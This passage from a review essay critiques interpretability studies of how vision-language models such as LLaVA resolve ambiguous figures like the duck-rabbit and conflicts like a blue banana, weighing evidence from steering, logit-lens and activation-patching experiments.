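| 10 hidden faces, towards face | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 hidden faces, towards background | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 young-old women, towards young | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 young-old women, towards old | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agate's headline result is that rabbit captions rise from 17% at the lowest steering strengths to 33%, or from two of the twelve drawings to four. If steering had no effect and the captions were independent, at least four of these six rabbit captions would come from the higher strength about a third of the time. The count never drops as the strength increases, which looks more like a real effect, but the same twelve drawings appear at every strength, so the counts are probably not independent.

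The fluency limit also gives an odd result here. The rabbit captions fail it at a steering strength of 8, with a perplexity ratio of 1.44, but pass easily at 16, with a ratio of 1.06. Stronger steering should harm fluency more, so the ratio is probably noisy with only one caption per picture.

For the hidden faces, Agate reports success rates of 60% when steering towards the face and 50% when steering towards the background. The face rate is twice what it was without steering. The background rate was the same without steering, and steering towards the background never produced more background captions.

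No caption called the young-old woman young or old at any steering strength. The steering did reach the language model, since one caption at the highest strength mentioned a dramatic eyelash and a flowing hair accessory like a feather. Agate describes the captions as losing fluency before their reading of the picture changes, but all twelve perplexity ratios for this group are between 1.03 and 1.17, which is within the limit. The test didn't include stronger steering, so it doesn't show whether that would work.

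Steering may also have scored zero simply because LLaVA's captions tend not to mention age. Panagopoulou and colleagues found that few of their models mentioned the woman's age. LLaVA might well caption a photograph of a clearly young woman as "a woman", and then even a perfect steering vector could score zero. Captioning the unambiguous control pictures would settle this, as would asking whether the woman is young or old while steering.

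The paper's abstract mislabels the young-old pictures, which makes this group look more informative than it is. It calls them "force-balanced", meaning that a forced choice splits the answers about evenly. In the body of the paper, the three Necker cubes gave near-even splits, while the young-old pictures among the ten gave lopsided answers. Agate never steered the Necker cubes, so whether steering could tip an evenly balanced picture towards one reading remains untested.

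### Where the choice between readings happens

Agate concludes that the choice happens after the vision encoder. The argument has three premises:

1. Features for both readings are active in the encoder on most pictures, whether the captions name one reading or none.
2. Changing the question can turn a caption without a reading into a choice, although the encoder never receives the question.
3. Steering the encoder's features changes some captions of the duck-rabbit but none of the young-old woman.

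Agate's counts of joint activation, even if accurate, don't measure the relative strength of the two readings. The encoder might represent the duck slightly more strongly than the rabbit in every duck-rabbit image, and that small difference might lead the language model to answer "duck" almost every time.

Suppose a duck-rabbit activates the duck features at 0.6 of their strength on a real duck, and the rabbit features at 0.5 of their strength on a real rabbit. If the log-odds of "duck" over "rabbit" in the caption are 30 times the difference between these values, they are 3, and the model captions the picture "duck" about 95% of the time. If the two values were swapped, the caption would be "rabbit" about 95% of the time. In this example, the encoder determines which caption is more likely, and the language model turns a small difference in feature strength into a large difference in how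 often each caption appears.

This could be tested with Agate's existing data. One of the paper's plots shows the average activity of both pools for every picture, with larger markers for more one-sided captions. Within each group, one could correlate the difference between the pools with the difference between the caption shares. If drawings with relatively stronger duck features also got more duck captions, the encoder would be contributing to the choice. The duck-rabbits vary little in their captions, so the hidden faces may be the better group to test.

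The premise about the question is sound for LLaVA, since the picture's tokens are the same whatever the user asks, so the language model determines whether a reading gets mentioned. This doesn't explain why 70% or more of the forced answers on seven pictures went to the same reading. An imbalance in the encoder is one possible explanation.

The steering results are mixed. If increasing rabbit activity in the encoder produces rabbit captions, then the encoder's output affects which animal the model reports, at least for some duck-rabbits. Only the failure on the young-old woman suggests that the encoder's features make no difference, and this is weak evidence because the steering might have failed for other reasons.

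One such reason is that many SAE features don't work well for steering. Joseph and colleagues measured this on the smaller version of CLIP by setting one feature at a time to a very high value, 150, on every patch. They compared CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words before and after, and scored each feature by the squared changes. A feature that moves all the probability onto one word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten words scores about 0.1.

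Of 12,000 features sampled from layer 11, only 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.1, and about 100 moved nearly everything onto a single word. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some of the rest may have no real effect on CLIP's output, some may only work together with other features, and some may have no suitable term in the list of words.

These numbers don't transfer directly to Agate's test, which used a larger CLIP, a different SAE, fifteen features at once and LLaVA's captions instead of CLIP's word probabilities. Steering fifteen features together might even help if the features depend on each other, but averaging them also weakens each one. At Agate's highest strength, each feature's direction is multiplied by only 16/15. If the fifteen directions have length one and are roughly at right angles, the combined vector has length about 4. Agate doesn't compare this with the usual length of a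 patch token, so it's hard to know whether even the strongest steering was strong.

Agate also leaves a comparison with random features for later work. That comparison matters for the duck-rabbit because anything that disrupts the duck reading might leave "rabbit" as the next most likely answer. Steering towards the duck at the same strengths produced no such change. This is somewhat reassuring, but it isn't a neutral comparison because it pushes the model towards the answer it already gives.

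### Evidence from other interventions

Another way to test where the choice happens is to change attention heads, the components that control which other positions a token takes information from. Agate reports that Ma and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLMs see?*, raised the model InternVL3-2B's accuracy on AmbiBench from 29% to 42% by amplifying what they call perceptual-switch heads. AmbiBench contains 2,238 ambiguous images, far more than either of the other two collections.

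A gain of 13 points suggests that a model can have useful information about ambiguous pictures without fully using it. Whether the gain supports Agate's conclusion depends on where the heads are, which Agate's summary doesn't specify. If they are in the language model, the gain is consistent with a choice made after the encoder.

The benchmark's composition also makes the result hard to interpret. *AmbiBench Metadata*, the dataset's description, lists bistable pictures as one of nine categories, alongside camouflage, colour, motion and others, so the overall gain might have come mostly from camouflaged animals. For a bistable picture, the reference answer can be a pair such as "duck; rabbit", so a model may have to report both readings to be fully correct. Learning to name two animals is different from switching between them, and neither is the same as having features for both active on one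 patch.

Pictures with hidden content show that the limit isn't always in the language model. *SemVink* (2025) tested leading vision-language models on 112 images with hidden text, objects and illusions. Their accuracy was between 0% and 5.36%, even with explicit prompting. Shrinking the images to a low resolution raised it above 99%. With Agate's ten pictures, by contrast, a new question was enough to get an answer.

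The most natural explanation is that the encoder represents the hidden content in a usable form only after the fine detail is removed. If so, where a reading gets lost depends on the kind of picture, and Agate's hidden faces may be more like these images than like the duck-rabbit. That would also fit Agate's lower rate of joint activation for the hidden faces, though the rate is too uncertain to confirm it.

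Agate added rabbit features to the duck-rabbit's representation but didn't try removing the duck features. If LLaVA switched to "rabbit" once the duck features were removed, that would show the rabbit information was strong enough to determine the answer without being amplified. The language model's activations need to be measured separately, and Takatsuki and colleagues did this for the duck-rabbit.

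## The duck-rabbit inside LLaVA's language model

If CLIP passes on features for both animals, a later part of LLaVA has to turn them into an answer that names one. Takatsuki and colleagues traced how the language model processes the duck-rabbit, from the visual tokens to the first word of the reply. They found evidence for the duck and for the rabbit on different patches of the same picture, and that naming only one animal is associated with counting only one object. Their behavioural tests cover five models of the LLaVA family and four others, but their evidence for the mechanism comes mainly from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

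### New drawings that turn from duck to rabbit

The best-known picture in the study is the duck-rabbit that *Harper's Weekly* printed in 1892. According to MathWorld's *Rabbit-Duck Illusion*, it came from a German humour magazine published the month before and was the basis for Jastrow's version. None of the models called the *Harper's* picture an illusion when asked to describe it, but they could still have learned from captions to answer "duck".

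Takatsuki and colleagues therefore added 50 new drawings, using a method that Geng, Park and Owens (2023), in *Visual Anagrams*, had introduced. It relies on a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. For a visual anagram, the model works with two prompts. At each step it estimates the noise in the picture x as if x were to become a duck. It also turns the picture by 90 degrees (R), estimates the noise as if the result were to become a rabbit, and turns that estimate back. The average of the two is what it removes:

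ε = ½ [ε(x, "duck") + R⁻¹ ε(Rx, "rabbit")]

The finished drawing looks like a duck in one position and like a rabbit when turned on its side. Takatsuki and colleagues generated 100 of these drawings and had another model, GPT-5-nano, name the animal five times in each position. They kept the 50 drawings for which at least four of the five answers were correct in each position. They tilted each drawing so that it looks like a duck at +45° and like a rabbit at −45°, and is ambiguous in between.

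Where exactly a drawing tips over depends on the model. For each model and drawing, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to the share of "bird" in the combined probability of "bird" and "rabbit" at each angle θ,

p(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − θ₀)))

and took θ₀, where the curve crosses 50%, as the boundary. LLaVA-1.5-7B has a usable boundary for 44 of the 50 drawings, and the other eight models for between 37 and 42.

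A drawing at its boundary may not be ambiguous in the way the duck-rabbit is. GPT-5-nano checked only the two end positions, and a drawing that looks like neither animal halfway between them would also pass through 50% there. People do see Harper's drawing both ways, so it matters that most of the results hold for both kinds of picture.

For the matching controls, an image editor produced a picture of a duck and a rabbit side by side, and erasing one animal left a picture of the other.

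### Turning the picture, circling a part, adding a hint

The researchers' standard question was "List every animal in the image, each in one word", and they started the model's reply with "I see a". They then read the probabilities of the next token. Longer words are split into several tokens, so "rabb" stands for "rabbit".

All five LLaVA models favour the duck when Harper's drawing is upright, but the rabbit when it is slightly rotated. The same reversal occurs with the new drawings but not with pictures of a duck beside a rabbit, so rotation doesn't simply make the models prefer the word "rabbit". People's answers also depend on orientation. Moreno Sánchez, Aznar Casanova and Torro Alves (2016), in *How does the mind handle uncertainty in ambiguous figures?*, briefly showed observers 17 rotations of an ambiguous figure and found that the uncertainty of their responses changed gradually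 as the figure turned.

Next, the researchers moved a thin red circle, 48 pixels across, over Harper's drawing. In the LLaVA models, a circle near the rabbit's mouth made rabbit words more likely, and one near the duck's beak made duck words more likely. These regions roughly match where people look. In *Eye-movement patterns for perceiving bistable figures*, Hsu and Chen (2025) tracked people's eyes and found different fixation patterns for the duck and the rabbit. People's gaze also moved to another region before they switched from seeing one animal to seeing the other.

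The resemblance to human gaze may have more to do with CLIP than with multimodal models in general. All five LLaVA models use CLIP as their encoder, and Takatsuki and colleagues cite earlier work in which red circles direct CLIP's response to part of a picture. Among the four other models, SmolVLM and IDEFICS2 also shifted towards the rabbit interpretation when the circle was near the rabbit's mouth, but the maps for Qwen2-VL and InstructBLIP fit the human pattern less clearly.

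Verbal hints also shift the answer. Some gave a first letter ("It starts with 'r'."), and others gave a fact or a setting ("It's terrestrial.", "It's Easter."). The letter hints had a stronger and more consistent effect. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they raised the probability of the hinted animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 on the ambiguous drawings, but only to between 0.03 and 0.05 on drawings of the other animal alone. A hint therefore works well only if the drawing partly resembles the hinted animal. On a plain rabbit, the letter "d" made "rabbit" less likely, but the probability went mainly to deer, dog and donkey rather than duck.

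*Do ambiguous images provide psychological insights?* describes a human precedent for the Easter hint. Brugger and Brugger (1993) showed the duck-rabbit to children and adults in Switzerland either around Easter or in October, and at Easter they tended to see a rabbit. The parallel is loose, because the model's prompt contains the word "Easter", which often occurs with "bunny" in text. Negating the hint didn't reverse its effect, which also suggests that the effect comes from an association with the word rather than an understanding of the occasion. By contrast, "not avian" and "not terrestrial" often shifted the answer the opposite way.

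Agate's forced choice left open whether the order of the options matters. Takatsuki and colleagues asked "Is it a bird or a rabbit?" and "Is it a rabbit or a bird?" about the new drawings. With both versions, rotating the drawings still reversed the answer in all nine models, generally near the usual boundary, but the order also affected some models' answers.

### One animal, even when asked for every animal

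The researchers measured how often a model would name two animals using beam search, which extends several continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. They kept eight continuations of up to 12 tokens each, then separately added up the probabilities of those that named one animal and those that named several. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, continuations naming several animals received about 10% of the probability when a new drawing was near its boundary, and less at other angles. On controls showing a duck and a rabbit side by side, they received 98%. The other four LLaVA models gave these continuations at most 3% on the ambiguous drawings and at least 99% on the controls.

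Because the question asks for every animal, the missing rabbit is more informative here than in Agate's neutral captions. The models listed both animals when there were two, even though the opening "I see a" sounds singular. When the researchers began the reply with "I see a rabbit", against LLaVA's preference on Harper's drawing, a full stop was still more likely to come next than "and".

Some models can depart from this default. After the extra sentence "There are two animals.", LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B gave 37–56% of the probability to answers naming more than one animal. Several other models gave 13–19%, and Qwen2-VL, SmolVLM and IDEFICS2 hardly changed. If anything, these figures overstate how often a model gave both readings, because "a rabbit and a cat" also counts as more than one animal.

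Takatsuki and colleagues suspected that the models name one animal because they treat the drawing as one object. When asked "How many objects are in the image?", the models answered "1" for the ambiguous pictures with a probability of 0.88 to 0.99, and "2" for the side-by-side animals with a probability of 0.87 to 0.99. But ordinary pictures of one and two things would also differ in both the count and the number of names, so this agreement alone is weak evidence about whether the count determines the naming or the reverse.

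A picture called Raven-Bear gives a better test. It is a figure-ground picture from Panagopoulou and colleagues' collection. The LLaVA models disagree on how many objects it shows, and they also disagree on how many animals to name:

| Model | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Beam probability naming both readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.66 | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 43% |
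| LLaVA-1.6 with Vicuna | 0.60 | 0.38 | 45% |
| LLaVA-1.6 with Mistral | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Llama 3 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0% |

The two models most confident that there is one object are also the only two that never name both readings. With only five models, that would happen by chance one time in ten. The three models that do name both readings all have Vicuna as their language model, and the other two have Mistral and Llama 3. A difference between Vicuna and the other language models might therefore explain both columns, even if the count doesn't influence the list. The pattern is also weak within the Vicuna group. LLaVA-1.6 leans towards one object, yet it names both readings about as often as LLaVA-1.5-13B, which leans towards two.

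Like other figure-ground pictures, Raven-Bear presents a milder conflict than the duck-rabbit, and "a bird and a bear" can be a correct description of it. The exception still shows that some models can list both readings of a bistable picture without a hint, at least when the readings occupy different regions.

### Where the two words come from

The first step of the mechanism uses direct logit attribution, which divides a word's final score among the parts of the network. A language model updates each position by addition: every layer adds an attention output a and the output f of a small feed-forward network. If u is the output vector for "bird" and x₀ the position's starting activation, then, apart from a rescaling at the end,

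logit("bird") = u·x₀ + Σ (u·a + u·f)

where the sum runs over the layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scores for "bird" and "rabb" both rise sharply from about layer 20 and remain in competition until the output. Between layers 20 and 26 much of the rise comes from attention, and most of that comes from attention to the visual tokens.

Both scores belong to the same position, the one that predicts the next word, so a single activation vector favours "bird" and "rabb" at the same time. This is as close as the study comes to finding both readings in one place, but the position isn't an image patch, and the analysis follows only these two words. If the scores for "horse" and "dog" also rose from layer 20, part of the increase for "bird" and "rabb" would just reflect that the reply calls for an animal.

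The researchers picked the four attention heads that most favour "bird" over "rabb" and the four that most favour "rabb". These heads attend to different parts of the drawing, each associated with one of the animals. The attention maps illustrate the idea of rival evidence, but single heads probably don't decide the answer. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removed heads from LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time and found no significant effect for most samples, so information from the picture seems to pass through many heads at once.

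Next, the researchers applied the logit lens to the visual tokens. They called a patch bird-dominant or rabbit-dominant if the corresponding word's highest probability at any layer exceeded 0.1. The duck-rabbit has both kinds of patch, in regions that roughly overlap those the heads attend to.

This is joint activation in the same image, but whether any single patch carries both readings remains open. With the lens, two words can both exceed 0.1 at one layer or peak at different layers, but the paper doesn't count patches that pass for both animals. The threshold can also hide a second reading. If a patch on the beak had a probability of 0.6 for "bird" and 0.08 for "rabb", it would count only as bird-dominant, although 0.08 is about 2,500 times what each token would get if probability were spread evenly over Vicuna's 32,000 tokens.

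Takatsuki and colleagues tested whether the dominant patches matter by setting the patches' embeddings, the vectors that enter the language model, to zero. When they zeroed one animal's patches, the probability of that animal fell to nearly zero. So LLaVA's probability for "rabbit" depends on the patches that the lens shows as rabbit-dominant. This also answers part of the worry about "horse" and "dog", because a general preference for animal words would not depend on particular patches.

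The deletion test is still rather blunt. It replaces tokens with zeros, whereas Neo and colleagues used an average, partly because visual tokens typically have much larger norms than text tokens and a replacement of typical size disturbs the model less. The paper also reports no control in which an equal number of other patches were deleted. Few patches in a line drawing contain ink, so removing any part of the outline might make the animal hard to recognise.

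A picture of a duck beside a rabbit would presumably also give both kinds of patch, so the lens alone can't distinguish it from the duck-rabbit. We also don't know whether a plain duck in the same style has any rabbit-dominant patches, because the researchers used the single-animal drawings only to test the verbal hints. The object count does distinguish the duck-rabbit from the pair, and the mechanism behind the count involves mostly different patches.

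### Rotation changes the patches, hints change the word

As Harper's drawing rotates between −5° and 5°, the range where LLaVA's answer is most easily swayed, the difference between the numbers of bird-dominant and rabbit-dominant patches broadly follows the difference between the two words' final scores. The same holds as the red circle moves. This is a correlation, but together with the deletion test it is good evidence that the balance of patches influences which animal LLaVA names.

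It also bears on Agate's claim that the choice between readings happens after the vision encoder. The tokens that enter the language model differ with the angle, and the answer changes with them. If a small rotation changes the answer by shifting the balance of patches between the two readings, then part of the choice depends on the encoder's output.

A verbal hint can't work this way because the question can't alter the visual tokens, as Veikherman and colleagues point out. Takatsuki and colleagues expected the hint to change which patches the model uses. In an attention head, a text position has a query vector q, and each visual token has a key vector k and a value vector. The head gives each token a weight proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the dimension of q and k, and adds up the values using these weights. The picture's keys and values are fixed, but the hint "It starts with 'r'"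 could alter q so that the rabbit's patches get more weight.

To test this, they took a run with a useful hint and replaced its queries with those from a run with an uninformative hint ("It starts with 'x'."), but only where the model compares them with the picture's keys. The change in these queries accounted for about 3% of the hint's effect on the difference between the scores of "bird" and "rabb". For rotation and the red circle, the contribution was negligible.

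Most of the hint's effect takes another route. The researchers replaced activations layer by layer and found that information about the letter moves from the hint to the final position mainly between layers 15 and 20. Early feed-forward networks also contribute a lot, perhaps by turning the letter into something closer to a word or an idea. Evidence from the picture then arrives at a position where the hint has already made one of the two words more likely.

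The model therefore takes in much the same evidence for a rabbit with or without the hint, and the hint affects which word it outputs. But the runs that Takatsuki and colleagues describe patching use first-letter hints, which are the kind most likely to affect only the choice of word. "It's Easter" might direct attention to the ears more than "It starts with 'r'" does. The query test also covers only three of the five LLaVA models, because the researchers' code doesn't work with the attention design in the other two.

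### The tokens that bring in "2" and "and"

Evidence for two animals on different patches explains why LLaVA can name either one, but not why it doesn't name both. For that, Takatsuki and colleagues turned to activation patching. They ran the model on an ambiguous drawing and on its control with two animals, then copied a single visual token from the control into the ambiguous run. They repeated this for each token in turn and measured two effects:

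- the change in the score of "2" minus that of "1" when the question is how many objects there are
- the change in the score of "and" minus that of a full stop when the model lists the animals

A small number of tokens strongly raised both. Most were neither bird-dominant nor rabbit-dominant, so the information that makes the model continue with "and" seems to be largely separate from the information about which animals are present. The lens did not identify these tokens well. It decoded "2" on some patches, but copying most of those patches had little effect. Takatsuki and colleagues connect this with Neo and colleagues' observation that number words on visual tokens often come from the language model's processing rather than from the picture.

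Tokens that matter for the number of objects but not for their identity may be register tokens, which are background patches with unusually large norms. These patches appear to hold information about the whole image. When Neo and colleagues replaced LLaVA-1.5's register tokens, about three per picture, the object disappeared from only 5% of the descriptions. It would be easy to check whether the tokens that bring in "and" also have unusually large norms.

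The patching result supports a link between the count and the list, and the link appears in all five LLaVA models. But the result doesn't show that counting one object causes the model to name only one animal. A copied token comes from a picture that contains two animals, and it may carry something like "there is another animal here". That would make both "2" and "and" more likely, without either depending on the other. A better test would change only the model's count on the ambiguous drawing, by steering along a direction that separates one object from two in unrelated pictures, such as pictures of cups or cars. If "and" then became more likely, that would be much stronger evidence that the count affects the list.

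The count can't be the whole explanation, because in the LLaVA model with Llama 3, some tokens strongly affected "and" but had little effect on "2".

For pictures like the duck-rabbit, the most plausible account is that evidence for both animals can coexist across the patches, but LLaVA names only one because it treats the drawing as a single thing. This fits the behaviour better than the idea that duck evidence erases rabbit evidence, because the rabbit patches are still present and can be deleted when LLaVA answers "duck". Duck and rabbit evidence could still partly suppress each other on the same patch.

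It is unclear how widely this account applies. Takatsuki and colleagues repeated most of the mechanistic analyses on the other LLaVA models, but in the newer ones they examined only the 576 tokens of the overall view and left the close-up tokens unchanged. They tested only the behaviour of the four models from other families. The experiments also don't test switching, because sampling a second answer from LLaVA's fixed representation isn't equivalent to a person seeing the animal change. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest studying models such as DeepEyes, which can select new views of a picture while they reason, but they don't take similar reports as evidence of similar experience.

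The human limit of one reading at a time also depends on what counts as one object. Most people who look at two identical duck-rabbits side by side can't at first see one as a duck and the other as a rabbit. In an experiment described in Beckman Institute's *When a duck is also a rabbit* (2011), Melinda Jensen and Kyle Mathewson asked 64 people to imagine the duck about to eat the rabbit. Most of those who had failed before could then see both. Mathewson (2018), in *Duck Eats Rabbit*, found that the phrase "next to" didn't help in the same way, apparently because it doesn't specify which figure is which. Takatsuki and colleagues propose showing a model two copies of the drawing and asking "What tries to eat what?". The readings would then be compatible because each could apply to a different copy, and a model that had evidence for both should be able to use it.

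## A blue banana: the colour seen against the colour expected

Unlike the duck-rabbit, a blue banana creates a conflict between the colour in the picture and the yellow that the model learned to expect. Researchers have tracked the words for the two colours through the language model to find out which one prevails and at which layer. Their results make it fairly clear that information about the blue usually reaches the language model. There is much less evidence on whether a visual feature for yellow is active at the same time as the one for blue.

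### Repainting 575 objects

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built Visual CounterFact, a dataset for this kind of conflict. They started with objects that have a well-known colour. They took some from a survey in which people listed the properties of things, keeping objects for which at least 30% of participants mentioned the same colour. GPT-4o supplied typical colours for the rest.

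For each object, the researchers looked for a photograph on a white background. To choose a wrong colour, they asked LLaVA-NeXT what colour the object is and picked at random from the five common colours with the lowest probabilities. A segmentation model outlined the object, and a program changed the hue inside the outline but kept the saturation and brightness. A blue strawberry therefore still has its seeds and shading. (Grey and black objects have almost no hue to change, so the researchers wrote separate rules for them.)

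A second set of pictures reverses the relative sizes of objects. Each shows two objects on a common baseline, with the normally smaller one enlarged to 250 pixels and the normally larger one shrunk to 80, so a fly may appear bigger than a strawberry. The paper reports 575 colour items and 877 size items. The later study of ten models used 493 of the colour items and 727 of the size items.

Some of the colour items are better than others for testing whether two colour features are active together. The dataset's page, *Visual Counterfact*, lists one expected colour for the banana, yellow, and shows it in blue. But it lists three expected colours for the Christmas stocking and four for the fire salamander, so there is no single expected-colour feature to look for. Even with the banana, a yellow feature could be responding to yellow left in the picture if the outline used for recolouring missed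 a thin rim of the fruit.

### "This strawberry" and "most strawberries"

Golovanevsky and colleagues asked three models two questions about each object: "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" For a blue strawberry, the correct answers are "blue" and "red". The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | "This", ordinary picture | "This", repainted | "Most", ordinary picture | "Most", repainted |
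|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

When the question is about the object in the picture, changing the object's colour lowers scores by 0.4 to 4.2 points. Most of the errors are about shade, such as answering "gold" instead of "orange". So answering "yellow" about a blue banana is a good example of the expected colour overriding the one seen, but it isn't typical of these three models.

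The effect in the opposite direction is much larger. When asked about strawberries in general, the models often give the colour of the one in the picture. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar failure with a watermelon whose rind is red. When told to ignore the picture and asked for the colour of a watermelon's outer shell, a model still answered "red".

Golovanevsky and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. With the "most" question and a repainted object, the probability of the expected colour rises in the middle to late layers, and then the seen colour overtakes it. With the "this" question, the seen colour is already clearly ahead by the middle layers, but the probability of the expected colour still shows a slight bump later on. They interpret this bump as a sign that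 the expected colour never quite disappears.

The lead switches between the two colours less widely than the paper's summary suggests. On questions using the word "most", it switched at least once for 58% of the colour items in LLaVA-NeXT, but for only 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro.

The researchers could also change which colour a model gave. They subtracted the last position's activation under the "most" question from its activation under the "this" question, averaged the difference over the dataset, and added the average at several neighbouring layers. When a model had wrongly given the expected colour, this switched its answer to the seen colour in 90–94% of cases. Steering in the opposite direction worked in only 46–57%. Because the two prompts differ only in the question, the steering vector presumably represents something like "answer from the picture". In LLaVA-NeXT, adding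 it raised the share of attention going to the picture by up to 40 percentage points, compared with 13 for changing the question itself. Steering selects which of two sources of information the model uses, and it would work the same whether or not the image patches encoded any yellow.

### Following "blue" and "yellow" through ten models

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, extended this approach to ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They asked "What color is the banana?" and tracked a score for each of the two colours. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the last position's activation h and kept the highest logit, or raw score, among several spellings of the colour. With LN for the normalisation and w_t for a spelling's output vector, this is:

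logit(blue) = max over spellings t of [ LN(h) · w_t ]

The six spellings are "blue", "Blue" and "BLUE", each with and without a leading space. Using the best-ranked spelling makes a large difference for some models. In BLIP-2, the seen colour's average rank in the vocabulary is 170 when only one spelling is checked and 2.8 when all six are.

The crossover is the first layer where the seen colour has a higher logit than the expected colour and still does at the next layer. The table gives the crossover's average depth as a share of the model's layers, then the share of items on which the seen colour, or the shown size relation, has the higher logit at the final layer.

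| Model | Crossover depth, colour | Seen colour ahead at the end | Shown size ahead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 36% | 91% | 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 40% | 82% | 64% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 91% | 75% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 96% | 92% |
| BLIP-2 | 62% | 92% | 58% |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 58% | 76% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 75% | 85% |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 87% | 74% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52% | 91% | 81% |
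| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 96% | – |

An early crossover doesn't guarantee that the seen colour wins. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2-8B cross at similar depths, but the seen colour wins on 96% of items in one and 58% in the other. Larger versions of the two weakest models do much better. The results from questions about size are less trustworthy, because changing "bigger" to "smaller" in the question reduced agreement with the original answers to about chance.

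The crossover depth may not mean much. The lens uses a matrix that fits the model's last layer, and earlier layers may represent the same information along other directions. "Yellow" might lead at layer 5 only because its output vector lies closer to activations that don't yet represent colour. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in a similar study, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, that the lens distorts intermediate states, and they treat it as an approximate diagnostic.

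Golovanevsky and colleagues found no crossover on 89% of Janus-Pro's colour items, while Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report an average crossover about a third of the way through the same model. The two studies used different questions and spelling rules, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but the difference makes it hard to treat the crossover as a fixed property of the model.

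### Is the blue weaker when "yellow" wins?

The central claim of the ten-model study is that failures don't come from poor vision. To test this, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran each model on the original picture and the repainted one, and measured the distance between the resulting activations, ‖h_blue − h_yellow‖, at three-quarters of the crossover depth. If a model fails because it didn't encode the blue, the distance should be smaller on the items it gets wrong than on those it gets right.

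The average distance generally isn't larger on items where the seen colour won than on items where the expected colour won. The ratio of the first average to the second lies between 0.81 and 1.20 across the ten models. The difference isn't statistically significant in six of them, and in three of the other four the distance was larger where the expected colour won.

The researchers also trained linear probes. In every 7–8B model, the probes had an AUROC above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the language model and about 0.99 or higher by the middle. Their confidence differed by less than 0.03 between successes and failures.

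Across the seven smaller models, the average gap between the two logits at the final layer had a correlation of 0.847 with success rate. The distance between activations, which they call encoding strength, had a correlation of only 0.198 with success rate.

These two correlations are weaker evidence than they look. An item counts as a success if the seen colour has a higher logit than the expected colour at the final layer. The first correlation therefore compares the average gap between the two logits with how often that gap is positive, so a high value is almost guaranteed. The second compares distances that aren't on a common scale. The typical distance is 179 in Janus-Pro and 3.8 in LLaVA-NeXT, probably in large part because activations are bigger in some models. With only seven models, an observed correlation of 0.198 is also compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.65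 and 0.83.

The comparisons within each model avoid the problem of scale, but the study's definition of failure makes them unreliable too. In InternVL2-8B, 212 of the 493 items count as failures. In a later experiment on 293 of the items, the same model was 83.6% accurate, a rate that would give about 81 errors in 493. Most of the 212 "failures" were therefore probably correct answers. The likely reason is that this model doesn't begin its answer with a colour. In InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-NeXT, the seen colour ranks between 69th and 559th at the position the researchers read, so the next word may well be "The", as in "The banana is blue". Comparing "blue" with "yellow" at that position is a poor guide to the model's eventual answer.

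The comparison makes more sense for LLaVA-OneVision and BLIP-2, where the seen colour is near the top of the ranking. Their distance ratios of 1.00 and 1.09 support the paper's claim, but the two models have only 22 and 32 failures.

A more basic limitation is that the distance doesn't show what differs between the two activations. Suppose a yellow banana gives a yellow feature an activation of 3 and a blue feature an activation of 0, and that the two features' directions are at right angles. If repainting the banana changes these values to 0 and 4, the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If it changes them to 3 and 5, the distance is also 5. The yellow feature is inactive in the first case and as active as before in the second, so the study's main measure can't distinguish exclusion from joint activation. Part of the distance may not concern colour, since a blue banana may also look less like a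 banana.

The probes don't appear to settle this. The paper's limitations section calls for probes trained on specific attribute labels, which suggests that the existing ones separated repainted pictures from ordinary ones, rather than blue things from green things. Such a probe could succeed just by detecting that the colour is unusual.

Still, the conclusion that blue usually gets through is probably right, because other evidence supports it. Veikherman and colleagues found traces of the correct property in most cases where a model answered wrongly. Li and colleagues trained an image generator to redraw pictures from a model's final-layer visual tokens. They tested it on pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, about which three models answered almost every question wrong. Between 93% and 98% of the redrawn animals also had the wrong number of legs. The generator had trained only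 on ordinary photographs, so it was unlikely to add or remove a leg unless the tokens contained that information. This experiment tested leg counts, though, so the result may not apply to colour.

### Swapping in the yellow banana

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also used activation patching, on 100 colour items in each of nine models. They ran a model on the blue banana and, at a layer near the crossover, replaced its activations with those from a run on the yellow banana. Replacing the activations at every position flipped 60–84% of the answers from the seen colour to the expected one, while replacing only those at the last position flipped 0–1%.

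The high flip rate would occur at any layer, so it does not prove that the crossover layer has a causal role, as the paper claims it does. Each layer of the language model computes its output from the activations of the layer before. Once all of those activations come from the yellow-banana run, the rest of the computation repeats that run, at least up to the first word of the answer. The flip rate then mostly reflects how often the model calls an ordinary banana yellow. None of the 900 items flipped in the opposite direction, which makes sense because nothing in a picture of a yellow banana favours "blue".

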